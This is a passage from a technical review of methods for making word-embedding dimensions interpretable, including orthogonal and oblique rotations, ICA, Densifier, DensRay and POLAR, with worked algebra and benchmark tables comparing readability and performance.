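| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.102 |

A rotation does not change cosine distances, so the whole gain comes from the top words of each dimension being better matched. Factor parsimony barely helps, as the algebra suggests. Of the other three criteria, parsimax scores highest for skip-gram and varimax for GloVe. Rotated skip-gram vectors scored higher than unrotated ones at 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. The most direct evidence of readability is the lists of top words that Park and colleagues print, but these cover only a few dimensions.

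Skip-gram scores on the cosine-based tests were the same to the last printed digit before and after all four rotations: a correlation of 0.374 on SimLex-999, 66.8% on semantic analogies and 65.2% on syntactic ones. Rotation preserves cosines, so this result confirms that the code works but adds nothing new about word vectors. Accuracy on four classification tasks changed by between −0.4 and +1.0 percentage points. One of the two kinds of classifier used, the random forest, splits the data on one coordinate at a time, so its results can depend on the choice of axes. The changes are tiny in any case, and on one task the rise from 92.0% to 92.2% is one more correct answer out of 500.

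Rotated dimensions have both positive and negative values, and both ends can be readable. In the parsimax version of skip-gram, the ratio was 1.596 for the highest words on each dimension and 1.499 for the lowest. But usually only one end of a given dimension is clear, and the ratios of the two ends had a correlation of −0.73. One dimension, for example, has *largest, oldest, longest* at the bottom and *were, hoc, recently, their, had* at the top, which have no clear theme. Where both ends make sense, they often hold words that occur side by side in sentences, such as *depends, depend, rely* at one end and *on, upon, onto* at the other.

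An easy way to tell which end of a dimension to read is to compare the top words' values at each end. The larger these values are, the higher the dimension's ratio tends to be, with a correlation of 0.85 for parsimax. When Park and colleagues scored only the end with the larger values, the parsimax average rose to 2.44. They give no such figure for the unrotated vectors, so 2.44 can't be fairly compared with 1.258.

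Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, reran the four criteria on 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors from text8, a small extract of Wikipedia. They first whitened the vectors, which gives every direction the same variance. The distance ratio rose from 1.04 without rotation to 1.26 under each of the four criteria. The criteria tie because every $c_j$ in whitened vectors is the same whatever the rotation, so the penalty in the simplified formula is constant and $\kappa$ makes no difference. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured straight-line distance, so their figures are not comparable with those of Park and colleagues, but they confirm the direction of the effect with different vectors and code.

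### A total that no rotation can raise

At first sight, a theorem by Zobnin rules out any such gain. Let $W$ be the table of word vectors, each scaled to length 1, with $W_i$ as the vector of word $i$. Zobnin scores dimension $k$ by

$$\text{interp}_k W = \sum_{i,j} W_{ik}W_{jk}\,(W_i\cdot W_j)$$

The score is high when similar words have similar values on the dimension. To get the total, add up over all dimensions. Since $\sum_k W_{ik}W_{jk}$ is just the dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$,

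$$\sum_k \text{interp}_k W = \sum_{i,j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The right side contains only entries of the Gram matrix, so no rotation can change the total. If one dimension scores higher after a rotation, at least one other must score lower.

Zobnin's proof of this is slightly longer, but it also identifies the highest-scoring axis. Let $G = W^TW$. An axis in direction $q$ has the score $q^TG^2q$, and the scores of any full set of perpendicular axes add up to the trace of $G^2$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue has the highest score. (Zobnin's paper has $(q^TGq)^2$ here, which equals $q^TG^2q$ only when $q$ is an eigenvector. The conclusion still holds because $G$ and $G^2$ have the same eigenvectors.) Taking the best axis first, then the best one perpendicular to it, and so on, gives the matrix $V$ from the singular value decomposition. These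 SVD axes, also called principal axes, concentrate as much of the fixed total as possible in the leading dimensions.

The three words from the earlier example, $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, show how this fits with the results of Park and colleagues. The last column gives the sum of fourth powers, which quartimax maximises.

| Axes | Zobnin's score, axis 1 | Axis 2 | Total | Fourth powers |
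|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.92 | 2.08 | 5 | 2.54 |
| Rotated 45° | 1.06 | 3.94 | 5 | 1.96 |
| SVD | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5 | 2.08 |
| Quartimax | 3.22 | 1.78 | 5 | 2.57 |

Zobnin's total stays at 5 in every row, while the fourth powers vary. The first SVD axis runs through $b$ and has the best individual score in the table, 4 out of 5, but it is hard to name because all three words have high values on it (0.8, 1 and 0.6). The quartimax axes lie about 6° from the original ones and nearly give $a$ and $c$ an axis each.

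The theorem depends on the form of the measure. Zobnin's score includes every pair of words, even those with middling values, and is quadratic in the direction of the axis. Any score of the form $q^TMq$, with $M$ a fixed matrix, has the same total over every set of perpendicular axes. The distance ratio does not have this form. It uses only five words per dimension, so a rotation can raise its average over all 300 dimensions. In the figures from Yamagiwa and colleagues, the ratio on the whitened vectors was 1.13 for the principal axes and 1.26 for varimax. People who interpret a dimension from its top words also disregard most of the vocabulary, so the ratio is the more relevant measure here, even though it is cruder.

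### Do the same axes come back after retraining?

A label on an axis is worth more if the axis reappears when someone trains the embedding again. In Zobnin's two separately trained models, the leading SVD axes did reappear, and in nearly the same order, while the later ones, with their nearly equal singular values, did not match reliably. (Zobnin shows the overlaps only in charts, so there is no exact figure to quote.)

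The leading axes of several published Russian models corresponded to function words, foreign words, first names and surnames, fairy-tale characters, and the vocabulary of Wikipedia's discussion pages. Many of these groups reflect the contents of the corpus more than the meaning of words. Zobnin also tried to label the axes automatically with grammatical and semantic tags, but reports that the descriptions were not good enough to print.

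Varimax relies on the shape of the cloud of vectors rather than on differences in variance, so it can still work when singular values are tied. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020), by Karl Rohe and Muzhe Zeng, argues that varimax can recover axes that exist in the data, against the long-held view that any rotation of the factors is as good as another. This works only if the cloud has preferred directions. If the vectors are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, the cloud looks the same from all sides and no rotation is better than any other.

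Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) turned this condition into a test in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. CLIP is a model that places images and texts in a shared space. The test finds the highest value that varimax can reach on the singular vectors of the embedding table. It then rotates each row independently at random, which destroys any shared preferred directions but keeps the lengths, and repeats the calculation many times. If the original value is far above the values from the rotated data, the space has directions worth finding. Embeddings of ImageNet photographs passed clearly, but embeddings of pure noise images did not (p = 0.81).

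Zhao and colleagues also prove that varimax finds the true axes, up to order and sign, if the coordinates on those axes are statistically independent and each has heavier tails (more extreme values) than a normal distribution. Word vectors seem to meet the second condition, since Yamagiwa and colleagues found heavy-tailed axes in fastText vectors for seven languages. Independence is doubtful, because a word's value on a food axis surely helps predict its value on an animal axis. Park and colleagues rotated 300-dimensional vectors from a single training run of each algorithm, so it remains unknown how many of their axes would reappear in a second run.

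### Putting a named concept on an axis

The rotations described so far leave to chance which concepts get an axis. Densifier, introduced in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (Rothe, Ebert and Schütze, 2016), lets the user choose. The user supplies a lexicon that labels words +1 or −1, for instance for positive or negative sentiment. Densifier then looks for a rotation that places words with different labels far apart on one chosen dimension and words with the same label close together. It improves the matrix in small steps. After each step the matrix is no longer orthogonal, so Densifier computes its singular value decomposition, $U\Sigma V^T$, and replaces it with the nearest orthogonal matrix, $UV^T$, before continuing.

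In vectors trained on tweets, the most positive words on the sentiment axis included *#blessed*, *inspiration* and *#happy*, although the lexicon contained no hashtags. In vectors trained on news, the concreteness axis ran from *tree*, *truck* and *kitchen* to *fundamental*, *obvious* and *legitimate*. About 300 labelled words were enough for good results. But the method only works for properties that the embedding encodes along some direction. In English news vectors, the values on the axis had a rank correlation with human labels of 0.62 for sentiment and concreteness, but 0.36 for word frequency.

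Dufter and Schütze replaced the step-by-step search with an exact solution, DensRay. Let $d_{vw} = e_v - e_w$ be the difference between the vectors of words $v$ and $w$, and let $q$ be the direction of the axis, with length 1. The two words lie $|q\cdot d_{vw}|$ apart on the axis. Densifier adds up these distances, while DensRay adds up their squares:

$$\max_{q}\;\; \alpha_{\neq}\!\!\sum_{\text{different labels}}\!\!(q\cdot d_{vw})^2 \;-\; \alpha_{=}\!\!\sum_{\text{same label}}\!\!(q\cdot d_{vw})^2$$

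The weights $\alpha_{\neq}$ and $\alpha_{=}$ can be 1 divided by the number of pairs in each sum, so that both sums become averages. Squaring makes the problem easy, because $(q\cdot d)^2 = q^T(dd^T)q$. The vector $q$ can then come out of both sums, which leaves

$$\max_q\; q^TAq, \qquad A = \alpha_{\neq}\!\!\sum_{\text{different}}\!\!d_{vw}d_{vw}^T - \alpha_{=}\!\!\sum_{\text{same}}\!d_{vw}d_{vw}^T$$

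$A$ is a symmetric matrix, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. We can write $q$ as a combination of them with coefficients $t_1, \dots, t_m$ whose squares add up to 1. Then $q^TAq = \sum_i t_i^2\mu_i$, which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues $\mu_i$. This average is highest when all the weight is on the largest eigenvalue, so the best axis is the corresponding eigenvector. The other eigenvectors give the remaining axes of the rotation.

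If both labels have equally many words, DensRay's axis is the line from the average negative word to the average positive one. The average of $dd^T$ over pairs with different labels is $C_+ + C_- + \delta\delta^T$, where $C_+$ and $C_-$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups and $\delta$ is the difference between their mean vectors. The average over pairs with the same label is $C_+ + C_-$, so subtracting it leaves only $\delta\delta^T$. All the other eigenvalues are then zero, so the second eigenvector is not the direction that encodes the concept second most strongly, as Dufter and Schütze describe it.

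The paper compares both methods with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups. The direction perpendicular to this boundary can serve as one axis, and any set of further axes perpendicular to it and to each other completes the rotation. Each method was trained on part of a lexicon and then ranked words that were not in its training data. The score is Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Seven of the eight tasks were about sentiment, in five languages, and one was about concreteness.

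| Task | Densifier | DensRay | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sentiment | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.565 |
| English sentiment, news | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.625 |
| English concreteness | 0.599 | 0.602 | 0.641 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.618 |

DensRay performs as well as Densifier and is more reliable. When Dufter and Schütze drew 40 random training lexicons of each size, Densifier's score collapsed on at least one lexicon of 512 words and one of 2,048, apparently because it repeatedly forces its matrix back to an orthogonal one. The SVM beats both on average, by a wide margin in French but only slightly in English news. All three preserve the original space equally well, so someone who needs a single labelled axis has little reason to choose another method over the SVM. DensRay's main advantage is that it has no settings to tune.

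### What perpendicular axes cannot do

A rotation preserves distances, but it restricts which concepts can have an axis, because the axes must be perpendicular and the concepts' directions need not be. Suppose the directions for two concepts are 60° apart. The axes are 90° apart, so the best compromise places each axis 15° from its concept. Extra dimensions don't help, because the two errors always add up to at least 30°. A word vector of length 1 that points exactly along the first concept then has a value of 0.97 on the first axis and 0.26 on the second, where a reader would expect zero. Placing the first axis exactly on its concept leaves the second axis 30° from its own. The error grows with the number of overlapping concepts. For ten concepts that are all 60° apart, the best compromise leaves each about 29° from its axis.

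Densifier also has to assume that the properties it separates do not correlate. Rothe and colleagues gave sentiment, concreteness and frequency separate dimensions on this assumption, and acknowledged that it might fail for other properties. DensRay handles several concepts one after another, so a later concept keeps only the part of its direction that is perpendicular to the earlier axes.

Recent work on large language models suggests that overlap is common. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) took directions for 28 scales of meaning in the embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models and found that a word's position along one direction affects how the model judges the word on the other scales. The effect grows with the cosine between the two directions, and it averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. *Semantic Structure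 of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar analysis to 32 scales in the Qwen3 models. These embeddings are parts of larger models, so the effect sizes need not carry over to skip-gram or GloVe, but the directions for ordinary concepts such as *good* and *kind* are unlikely to be perpendicular there either.

A linear transformation also cannot produce more axes than the embedding has dimensions, as Yamagiwa and colleagues note. A 300-dimensional embedding therefore has only 300 axes for a vocabulary of over 300,000 words. Using both ends of each axis would give at most 600 themes, and fewer in practice, because one end is usually much clearer than the other.

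Finally, the vectors stay dense. Rotation makes many coordinates small but hardly any zero, so the full description of a word still takes 300 numbers. To measure how much information the large coordinates hold on their own, Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values for each word, set the rest to zero and reran the benchmarks. The table gives the results for unwhitened vectors, with the best of the four Crawford-Ferguson rotations in each case. Their analogy test is more lenient than usual because it accepts the right answer anywhere in the top ten.

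| Coordinates kept per word | Analogies, original axes | Analogies, rotated | Similarity, original axes | Similarity, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

After rotation, a word's ten largest coordinates score about twice as high on analogies as before, but still less than half as high as the full vector. A person who reads only a word's ten strongest themes therefore misses much of what the program uses. Part of this loss depends on the criterion used to choose the rotation. When Yamagiwa and colleagues took the rotation from independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent axes, ten coordinates scored 0.41 on analogies and 0.39 on similarity.

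### How much goes when the unreadable dimensions go

Park and colleagues suggest removing dimensions that are irrelevant to a task, to save storage and simplify later models. But a rotation is guaranteed to preserve distances only if every dimension is kept.

The average loss is easy to calculate. The squared distance between two words is the sum of their squared differences on each axis, and averaged over all pairs of words it comes to

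$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = 2\sum_{k}s_k^2$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $s_k^2$ is the variance along axis $k$. Dropping an axis therefore removes exactly its share of the variance from the average squared distance. Principal axes are the best case, because no other set of the same size keeps as much variance. Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, report the shares for three widely used 300-dimensional embeddings:

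| Principal axes kept | GloVe | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 52.9% | 62.8% | 74.5% |
| First 200 | 90.0% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Selecting 100 axes for their readability preserves at most the percentages of variance in the first row. If the rotation has spread the variance evenly, as a large $\kappa$ encourages, 100 of 300 axes preserve only a third of it.

Much of this loss doesn't show up on benchmarks. GloVe scores on 13 word similarity lists levelled off at about 200 principal axes, as did scores on sentence classification. Raunak and colleagues conclude that a third of the axes can be removed without affecting performance, but by the strict standard, removing them loses 10% to 15% of the average squared distance. The axes with the most variance also don't always matter most. On a test of whether averaged word vectors reveal how deeply a sentence's grammar is nested,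 the 100 fastText axes with the least variance scored 56.8% and the 100 with the most scored 50.7%, so a dimension that looks like noise to a reader may carry grammatical information.

Cutting dimensions changes a word's nearest neighbours more than it changes scores. Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, trained 200-dimensional skip-gram vectors on a collection of fairy tales and cut them down to their leading principal axes. On average, words kept 59% of their ten nearest neighbours with 100 axes, 40% with 50 and 28% with 32. The corpus was small, with a vocabulary of under 18,000 words. They also subtracted the average vector before cutting, which changes cosines by itself, so some of the loss may not come from the missing axes. Even so, keeping half the dimensions lost about four neighbours in ten,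 although half the dimensions held well over half the variance in the larger embeddings above.

The share of neighbours kept varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation across words of about 20 percentage points at 32 axes. Skip-gram words kept more of their neighbours when the closest ones were clearly closer than the next ones down.

For a single task, a few well-chosen dimensions can be enough. Rothe and colleagues trained a neural network to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Its accuracy was 66.6% with all 400 dimensions of their Twitter vectors, 66.2% with 40 Densifier dimensions and 64.6% with 4. Training ran over 20 times as fast with 40 dimensions. Their claim that no information is lost is too strong. On Czech film reviews, going from 400 to 4 dimensions lowered the score by 3.2 points. The tweet network also received scores from sentiment lexicons,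 so it did not depend on the embedding alone, and its accuracy would not show whether *France* was still near *Germany*.

Current text embeddings show the same division between tasks. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that dropping dimensions harms classification least, followed by clustering, and harms retrieval and similarity more. Two of the models classified texts almost as well with 8 dimensions, 0.2% of the original number, as with all of them. Loganathan and colleagues tested retrieval on a collection of scientific abstracts, cutting the 384-dimensional vectors of a small sentence encoder to 128, 64 and 32 principal axes. The share of relevant documents among the top ten results fell by 2.6, 9.2 and 18.6 percentage points, respectively.

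Information is sometimes removed on purpose. Dufter and Schütze used DensRay to find a gender axis, then deleted it to reduce stereotypes in the vectors for occupations. The cosine between *skipper* and *man* fell from 0.27 to 0.25, while that between *skipper* and *woman* rose from 0.11 to 0.17. The largest gap in favour of *woman* was 0.23 before the deletion, for *actress*, and 0.11 afterwards, for *lawyer*. Removing one axis out of 300 noticeably changed some cosines but left the largest gaps at about half their original size, presumably because other axes also hold information about gender.

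## What changes when the linear map is not a rotation?

Perpendicular axes cannot all point exactly at concepts that overlap. A linear map can tilt and stretch the axes to fit such concepts, but this changes the dot products between the word vectors. If the map has an inverse, anyone who keeps the map can recover the original geometry.

### Recovering the original dot products

Let $X$ hold the original vectors, one word per row, and let $B$ be an invertible square matrix. The new vectors are the rows of $S = XB$. Since $X = SB^{-1}$, the original Gram matrix is

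$$XX^T = SB^{-1}(B^{-1})^TS^T = S(B^TB)^{-1}S^T$$

For a rotation, $B^TB$ is the identity matrix and the formula shrinks to $XX^T = SS^T$. For other maps, write $m_{kl}$ for the entries of $(B^TB)^{-1}$ and $s_{ik}$ for the value of word $i$ on dimension $k$. The original dot product of words $i$ and $j$ is then

$$x_i\cdot x_j = \sum_k m_{kk}\,s_{ik}s_{jk} + \sum_{k\neq l} m_{kl}\,s_{ik}s_{jl}$$

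After a rotation, only the first sum remains and every weight is 1, so similarity is a sum of one term per dimension. A reader can then say that *lawyer* and *judge* are similar partly because both have high values on a law dimension. The second sum undermines this kind of explanation because it multiplies, for example, one word's law value by the other's government value, and 300 dimensions form 44,850 such pairs.

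With such a map, the ordinary dot product of the new vectors is a sum of one term per dimension, but it measures a different similarity from the original. Users can recover the original similarity from the formula above or a saved copy of the original vectors, but it does not split into one term per new dimension. Only maps that rotate the axes first and then rescale them avoid this problem, because $(B^TB)^{-1}$ is then diagonal and the second sum is zero.

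Take two concepts whose directions are 60° apart, and two words of length 1 that point exactly along them. Their cosine is 0.5. There are two ways to give words coordinates on tilted axes, and they change this cosine in opposite directions:

- Mixture coordinates describe a word as so much of the first axis plus so much of the second. The two words become $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which is ideal for a reader, but their cosine falls to 0.
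- Projection coordinates are the word's dot products with each axis. The words become $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, and their cosine rises to 0.8.

On perpendicular axes of length 1 both methods give the same numbers. On tilted axes the recovery formula returns 0.5 from either version.

### Oblique rotation

Factor analysts often let their axes tilt, since the traits behind a questionnaire can be correlated. Park and colleagues ran all four of their rotation criteria in this oblique form as well as the orthogonal one. If $A$ is the original table and $\Lambda = AT$ the new one, then $A = \Lambda T^{-1}$, so each word is a mixture of the rows of $T^{-1}$, with its new coordinates as the amounts. The only constraint is

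$$\text{diag}\left(T^{-1}(T^{-1})^T\right) = I$$

which gives every axis length 1 but allows any angle between axes. In 300 dimensions this leaves 89,700 numbers free, twice as many as an orthogonal rotation does. In the recovery formula, the weights $m_{kl}$ are simply the cosines between the axes.

The results for skip-gram with the varimax criterion were:

| | Original | Orthogonal | Oblique |
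|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 correlation | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.422 |
| Semantic analogies | 66.8% | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| Syntactic analogies | 65.2% | 65.2% | 62.4% |
| Distance ratio (readability) | 1.258 | 1.477 | 1.398 |

A map that preserved cosines would have left the first three rows unchanged, as the orthogonal map did. The gain on SimLex-999 and the loss of about 300 correct answers on syntactic analogies therefore both show that the geometry changed. The change may still be useful to someone who wants cosines that match human ratings.

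The gain also seems to depend little on how readable the axes are. When Park and colleagues varied the criterion's weight $\kappa$ from 0 to 1, the SimLex-999 score stayed between 0.417 and 0.422, while the distance ratio, measured at the stronger end of each dimension, fell from about 2.0 to 1.17.

Oblique (tilted) axes were harder to read than orthogonal ones as measured by the distance ratio, under all four criteria and for both skip-gram and GloVe, even though they should be easier to read because they can follow overlapping concepts. This is weak evidence against them, because the oblique map changes the distances used to calculate the ratio. The gap also nearly vanishes for varimax when only the stronger end of each dimension counts (2.02 for oblique, 2.00 for orthogonal). The top-word lists in the paper come from orthogonal rotations, so readers cannot use them to compare the two kinds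 of axes.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for axes on which the words' values are as far as possible from a normal distribution. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, so the least normal axes are the best candidates for unmixed quantities. The values on an axis for a readable theme should also be far from normally distributed, with most words near zero on a food axis, for example, and a few very high.

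The procedure centres, whitens and then rotates the vectors. Centring subtracts the average word vector from every vector. This preserves the distances between words but changes their cosines, because angles are now measured from a different origin. Whitening rotates the centred vectors $X$ onto their principal axes and divides the coordinates on each axis by their standard deviation, $Z = XUD^{-1}$, so that all directions have the same variance. The final orthogonal rotation, $S = ZR$, maximises the departure from normality along the axes and preserves the distances and angles between the whitened vectors.

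The three words from the earlier example, $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, show how much can change before the rotation even starts:

| After | cos *ab* | cos *bc* | cos *ac* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Centring | 0.32 | −0.55 | −0.96 |
| Whitening | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Final rotation | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Whitening has made all three pairs equally similar. This is an extreme case, because whitening always turns three points in two dimensions into an equilateral triangle, whereas a real vocabulary has far more words than dimensions. Even here, the average vector, the principal axes and the standard deviations are enough to restore the original vectors.

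After whitening alone, the original similarity can still be computed with one term per dimension, weighted by the variances $D^2$. After the final rotation, the weight matrix becomes $R^TD^2R$, which is generally not diagonal. The rotation preserves distances among the whitened vectors, but it adds cross-terms to the formula for distances among the original vectors.

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how whitening affected the performance of their text8 vectors. With all 300 components, average accuracy on analogies fell from 0.62 to 0.54 and the average similarity correlation from 0.48 to 0.45. Grammatical analogies lost the most accuracy, with comparatives falling from 0.56 to 0.42 and past tenses from 0.52 to 0.40, while world capitals fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Both sets of vectors were already centred, so these figures exclude any effect of centring.

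In return, the axes are much easier to read. The next table compares four sets of axes for the same whitened vectors. The sets differ only by a rotation, so their distance ratios are comparable. The remaining columns give analogy accuracy when each word keeps only its largest components.

| Axes | Distance ratio | 1 component | 10 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened without turning the axes | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
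| Principal axes | 1.13 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ICA | 1.57 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Yamagiwa and colleagues describe a word's meaning as a combination of a few axes. For example, *Ferrari* has high values on an axis for cars and another for Italian things, and *Kurosawa* has high values on axes for film and Japan. The number of axes needed depends on the question. Ten ICA components per word scored 0.90 on the capitals of well-known countries, compared with 0.97 for all 300. On past tenses, ten components scored only 0.17, compared with 0.40 for all 300.

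Yamagiwa and colleagues also applied the rotation that ICA had found to the centred vectors without rescaling them, which avoids the losses from whitening. This version keeps every distance and the full benchmark scores. Applying the same rotation to the uncentred vectors would keep every cosine too, and would leave the words in the same order along each axis as in the centred version. However, the top words can differ from those of true ICA, because the rotation now mixes axes of unequal size. The distance ratio of 1.57 is for the whitened version, so the readability of the unwhitened one is less certain, although its ten largest components did slightly better on analogies (0.41 against 0.37).

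### Do the same components appear in other languages and models?

Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to fastText vectors for seven languages, with 50,000 words in each, and then used translation pairs to find axes whose values correlated across languages. Most of the hundred best-matched English axes had a clear partner in Spanish, while principal axes matched poorly. The five best-matched themes across the languages were first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals.

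They repeated the comparison between English fastText and BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Again, many axes in one model had a clear counterpart in the other. Two occurrences of *shore* that meant the edge of the sea had high values on BERT's axis for ships and the sea, but a third, from the phrase *shore up*, had a value close to zero.

One test of this agreement matched up the axes of English and another language, then took the nearest word in the other language as each English word's translation. This was right 19% of the time with ICA and 1% with principal axes. An orthogonal rotation fitted to known translations got 85%. Yamagiwa and colleagues call ICA's performance comparable to that of the fitted methods, but this was true only after they distorted each language's vectors by multiplying them by a different random matrix. The fitted rotation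 then fell to 19%, and ICA stayed at 19%.

ICA is so stable here because whitening cancels any earlier invertible linear map, up to a rotation. ICA should therefore find the same components whichever of the equally good solutions training reached. But the result without distortion suggests that the ordinary geometries of two languages share much more than matching single axes can capture.

ICA does not put its axes in any particular order. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) orders them so that neighbouring axes have similar top words, by treating the task as a travelling salesman problem with axes as cities. In 300-dimensional GloVe, one sequence of axes goes from Eastern Europe through Germany, France, Canada and Australia to English towns and then football. Reordering preserves all dot products, but merging neighbouring axes to save space changes them. The merged vectors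 still did as well as or better than principal components on most of the tests. *SCDTour* (2025) uses the same kind of sorting and merging to detect changes in word meaning, and reports that the merged axes preserve performance on that task.

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies ICA to the internal vectors of large language models, using the token embeddings and layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Expert annotators examined 150 randomly chosen components and labelled 127 with high confidence. The sample included only components on which the algorithm had converged, so the labelled share could be lower across all components. About a third of the 150 responded mainly to particular words, and others to short phrases, topics or repetition.

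Liu and Han keep two matrices for each layer. The reading map measures how strongly a component is present in a vector, and the writing map gives the direction to move the vector to change that component. With a rotation, the same set of directions would work for both. The two maps differ in the same way as projection and mixture coordinates.

Liu and Han's procedure loses some information that plain ICA would keep. It first scales every vector to length 1, which makes the fitting more stable but discards the lengths. In some layers, the algorithm also converged only when they asked for fewer components than the layer has dimensions, so the resulting map has no inverse.

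Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, used only 32 components to study 25 current text-embedding models. They fitted ICA to pairs of texts, such as questions and their answers, and checked whether the difference within pairs was concentrated in a few components. Models with more concentrated differences scored higher on one question-answering test (a rank correlation of 0.81), but the link was weak on a summarisation test (0.18). With more components, ICA either showed no such concentration or failed to converge, which they attributed to small, uniform datasets. The map to 32 components has no inverse, but that does no harm here because the benchmark scores still come from the original vectors.

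### Antonym pairs as axes

*The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) introduced POLAR, a method that starts with named axes, whereas people have to name ICA's axes afterwards. It borrows from the semantic differential, a questionnaire on which people rate a concept between opposites such as *hot* and *cold*. POLAR subtracts the vector of one word in an antonym pair from that of the other and uses the difference as an axis. Mathew and colleagues used 1,468 pairs, so a 300-dimensional vector becomes one with 1,468 coordinates.

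These are mixture coordinates. Let $A$ be the table of differences, one pair per row, and $w$ a word's original vector. POLAR looks for coordinates $e$ with $A^Te = w$. If the pairs cover all 300 dimensions, infinitely many mixtures work, and the method takes the one with the smallest length:

$$e = A(A^TA)^{-1}w$$

Multiplying by $A^T$ gives back $w$ exactly, so the new vectors hold all the old information. The geometry is different, however, because the dot product of two new vectors is

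$$e_i\cdot e_j = w_i^T(A^TA)^{-1}w_j$$

The matrix $A^TA$ is large in directions where antonyms differ a lot, and its inverse shrinks those directions. POLAR therefore does something close to whitening, but the scaling is computed from antonym differences instead of from the vocabulary.

With fewer than 300 pairs, the transformed space loses some of the original information. Close to 300, the calculation becomes unstable, and Mathew and colleagues left that range out of their charts. Two nearly parallel axes show why. If they are 5° apart, a vector of length 1 at right angles to the first has the mixture coordinates −11.4 and 11.5, and a tiny change in either axis changes both numbers drastically. With many more than 300 pairs, there are more ways to build the same vector without such extreme coordinates.

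The scores for the full set of pairs went in different directions:

| Test | word2vec | with POLAR | GloVe | with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.442 | 0.433 | 0.374 | 0.455 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.646 | 0.733 |
| Analogies | 0.740 | 0.704 | 0.751 | 0.727 |
| Film review sentiment | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.818 |

After the POLAR transformation, word2vec did worse on eight of nine similarity lists, while GloVe did better on seven. Mathew and colleagues conclude that POLAR adds interpretability without compromising performance. That is fair for the classification tasks, where most changes were small, but the cosines clearly changed for both embeddings. The WordSim-353 results also fit the comparison with whitening, since the closely related constraint that Carrington and colleagues tried also raised the GloVe score and lowered the word2vec score on that list. On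 SimLex-999, it raised both scores.

Each POLAR axis has a label, so readability depends on whether the axes with the largest values suit the word. Three annotators saw ten antonym pairs for each of 100 words, five that POLAR ranked highest and five from its lower half, and picked the five that described the word best. The pair they chose most often was among POLAR's top five for 88% of the words, compared with 50% expected by chance. All five matched for only 9% of the words, but the annotators themselves agreed on just 2.4 pairs on average. The printed examples are also mixed, with *mobile–stationary* and *ear–eye* among the top pairs for *phone*, but also *fix–science*.

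In models such as BERT, a word's vector depends on the sentence, so a pair like *hot–cold* has no single difference vector. SensePOLAR, which Jan Engler and colleagues published in 2022, extends the approach to these contextual embeddings and accounts for a word's different senses.

In *Changing the Basis of Contextual Representations with Explicit Semantics*, Ficsor and Berend (2021) whiten contextual vectors and map them onto 45 named dimensions, each a broad category from WordNet, a lexical database. The weight between an original dimension and a category depends on how much the distribution of the category's words along that dimension differs from that of all other words. For the smaller of two BERT models, the largest of a word's 45 values identified its category 65% of the time. A classifier trained on the original vectors reached 74%, and one trained on 45 principal components reached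 57%. The named dimensions thus keep more of the relevant information than the same number of principal components, but the original vectors cannot be recovered after the cut from 768 dimensions to 45.

### Category averages as axes

Şenel and colleagues tried a simpler way to name axes as a baseline for their own training method. They averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each of their 300 groups from *Roget's Thesaurus* and projected every word onto the 300 averages. They also projected every word onto 300 randomly chosen words, repeating this ten times. The SEMCAT scores below use a minimum group size of five.

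| | GloVe | 300 category averages | 300 random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMCAT score (readability) | 29.2 | 65.0 | 47.6 |
| Word similarity, 13 lists | 0.552 | 0.252 | 0.115 |
| Semantic analogies | 78.9% | 12.4% | 2.8% |
| Syntactic analogies | 64.1% | 19.7% | 4.4% |
| Film review sentiment | 72.6% | 77.3% | 51.8% |

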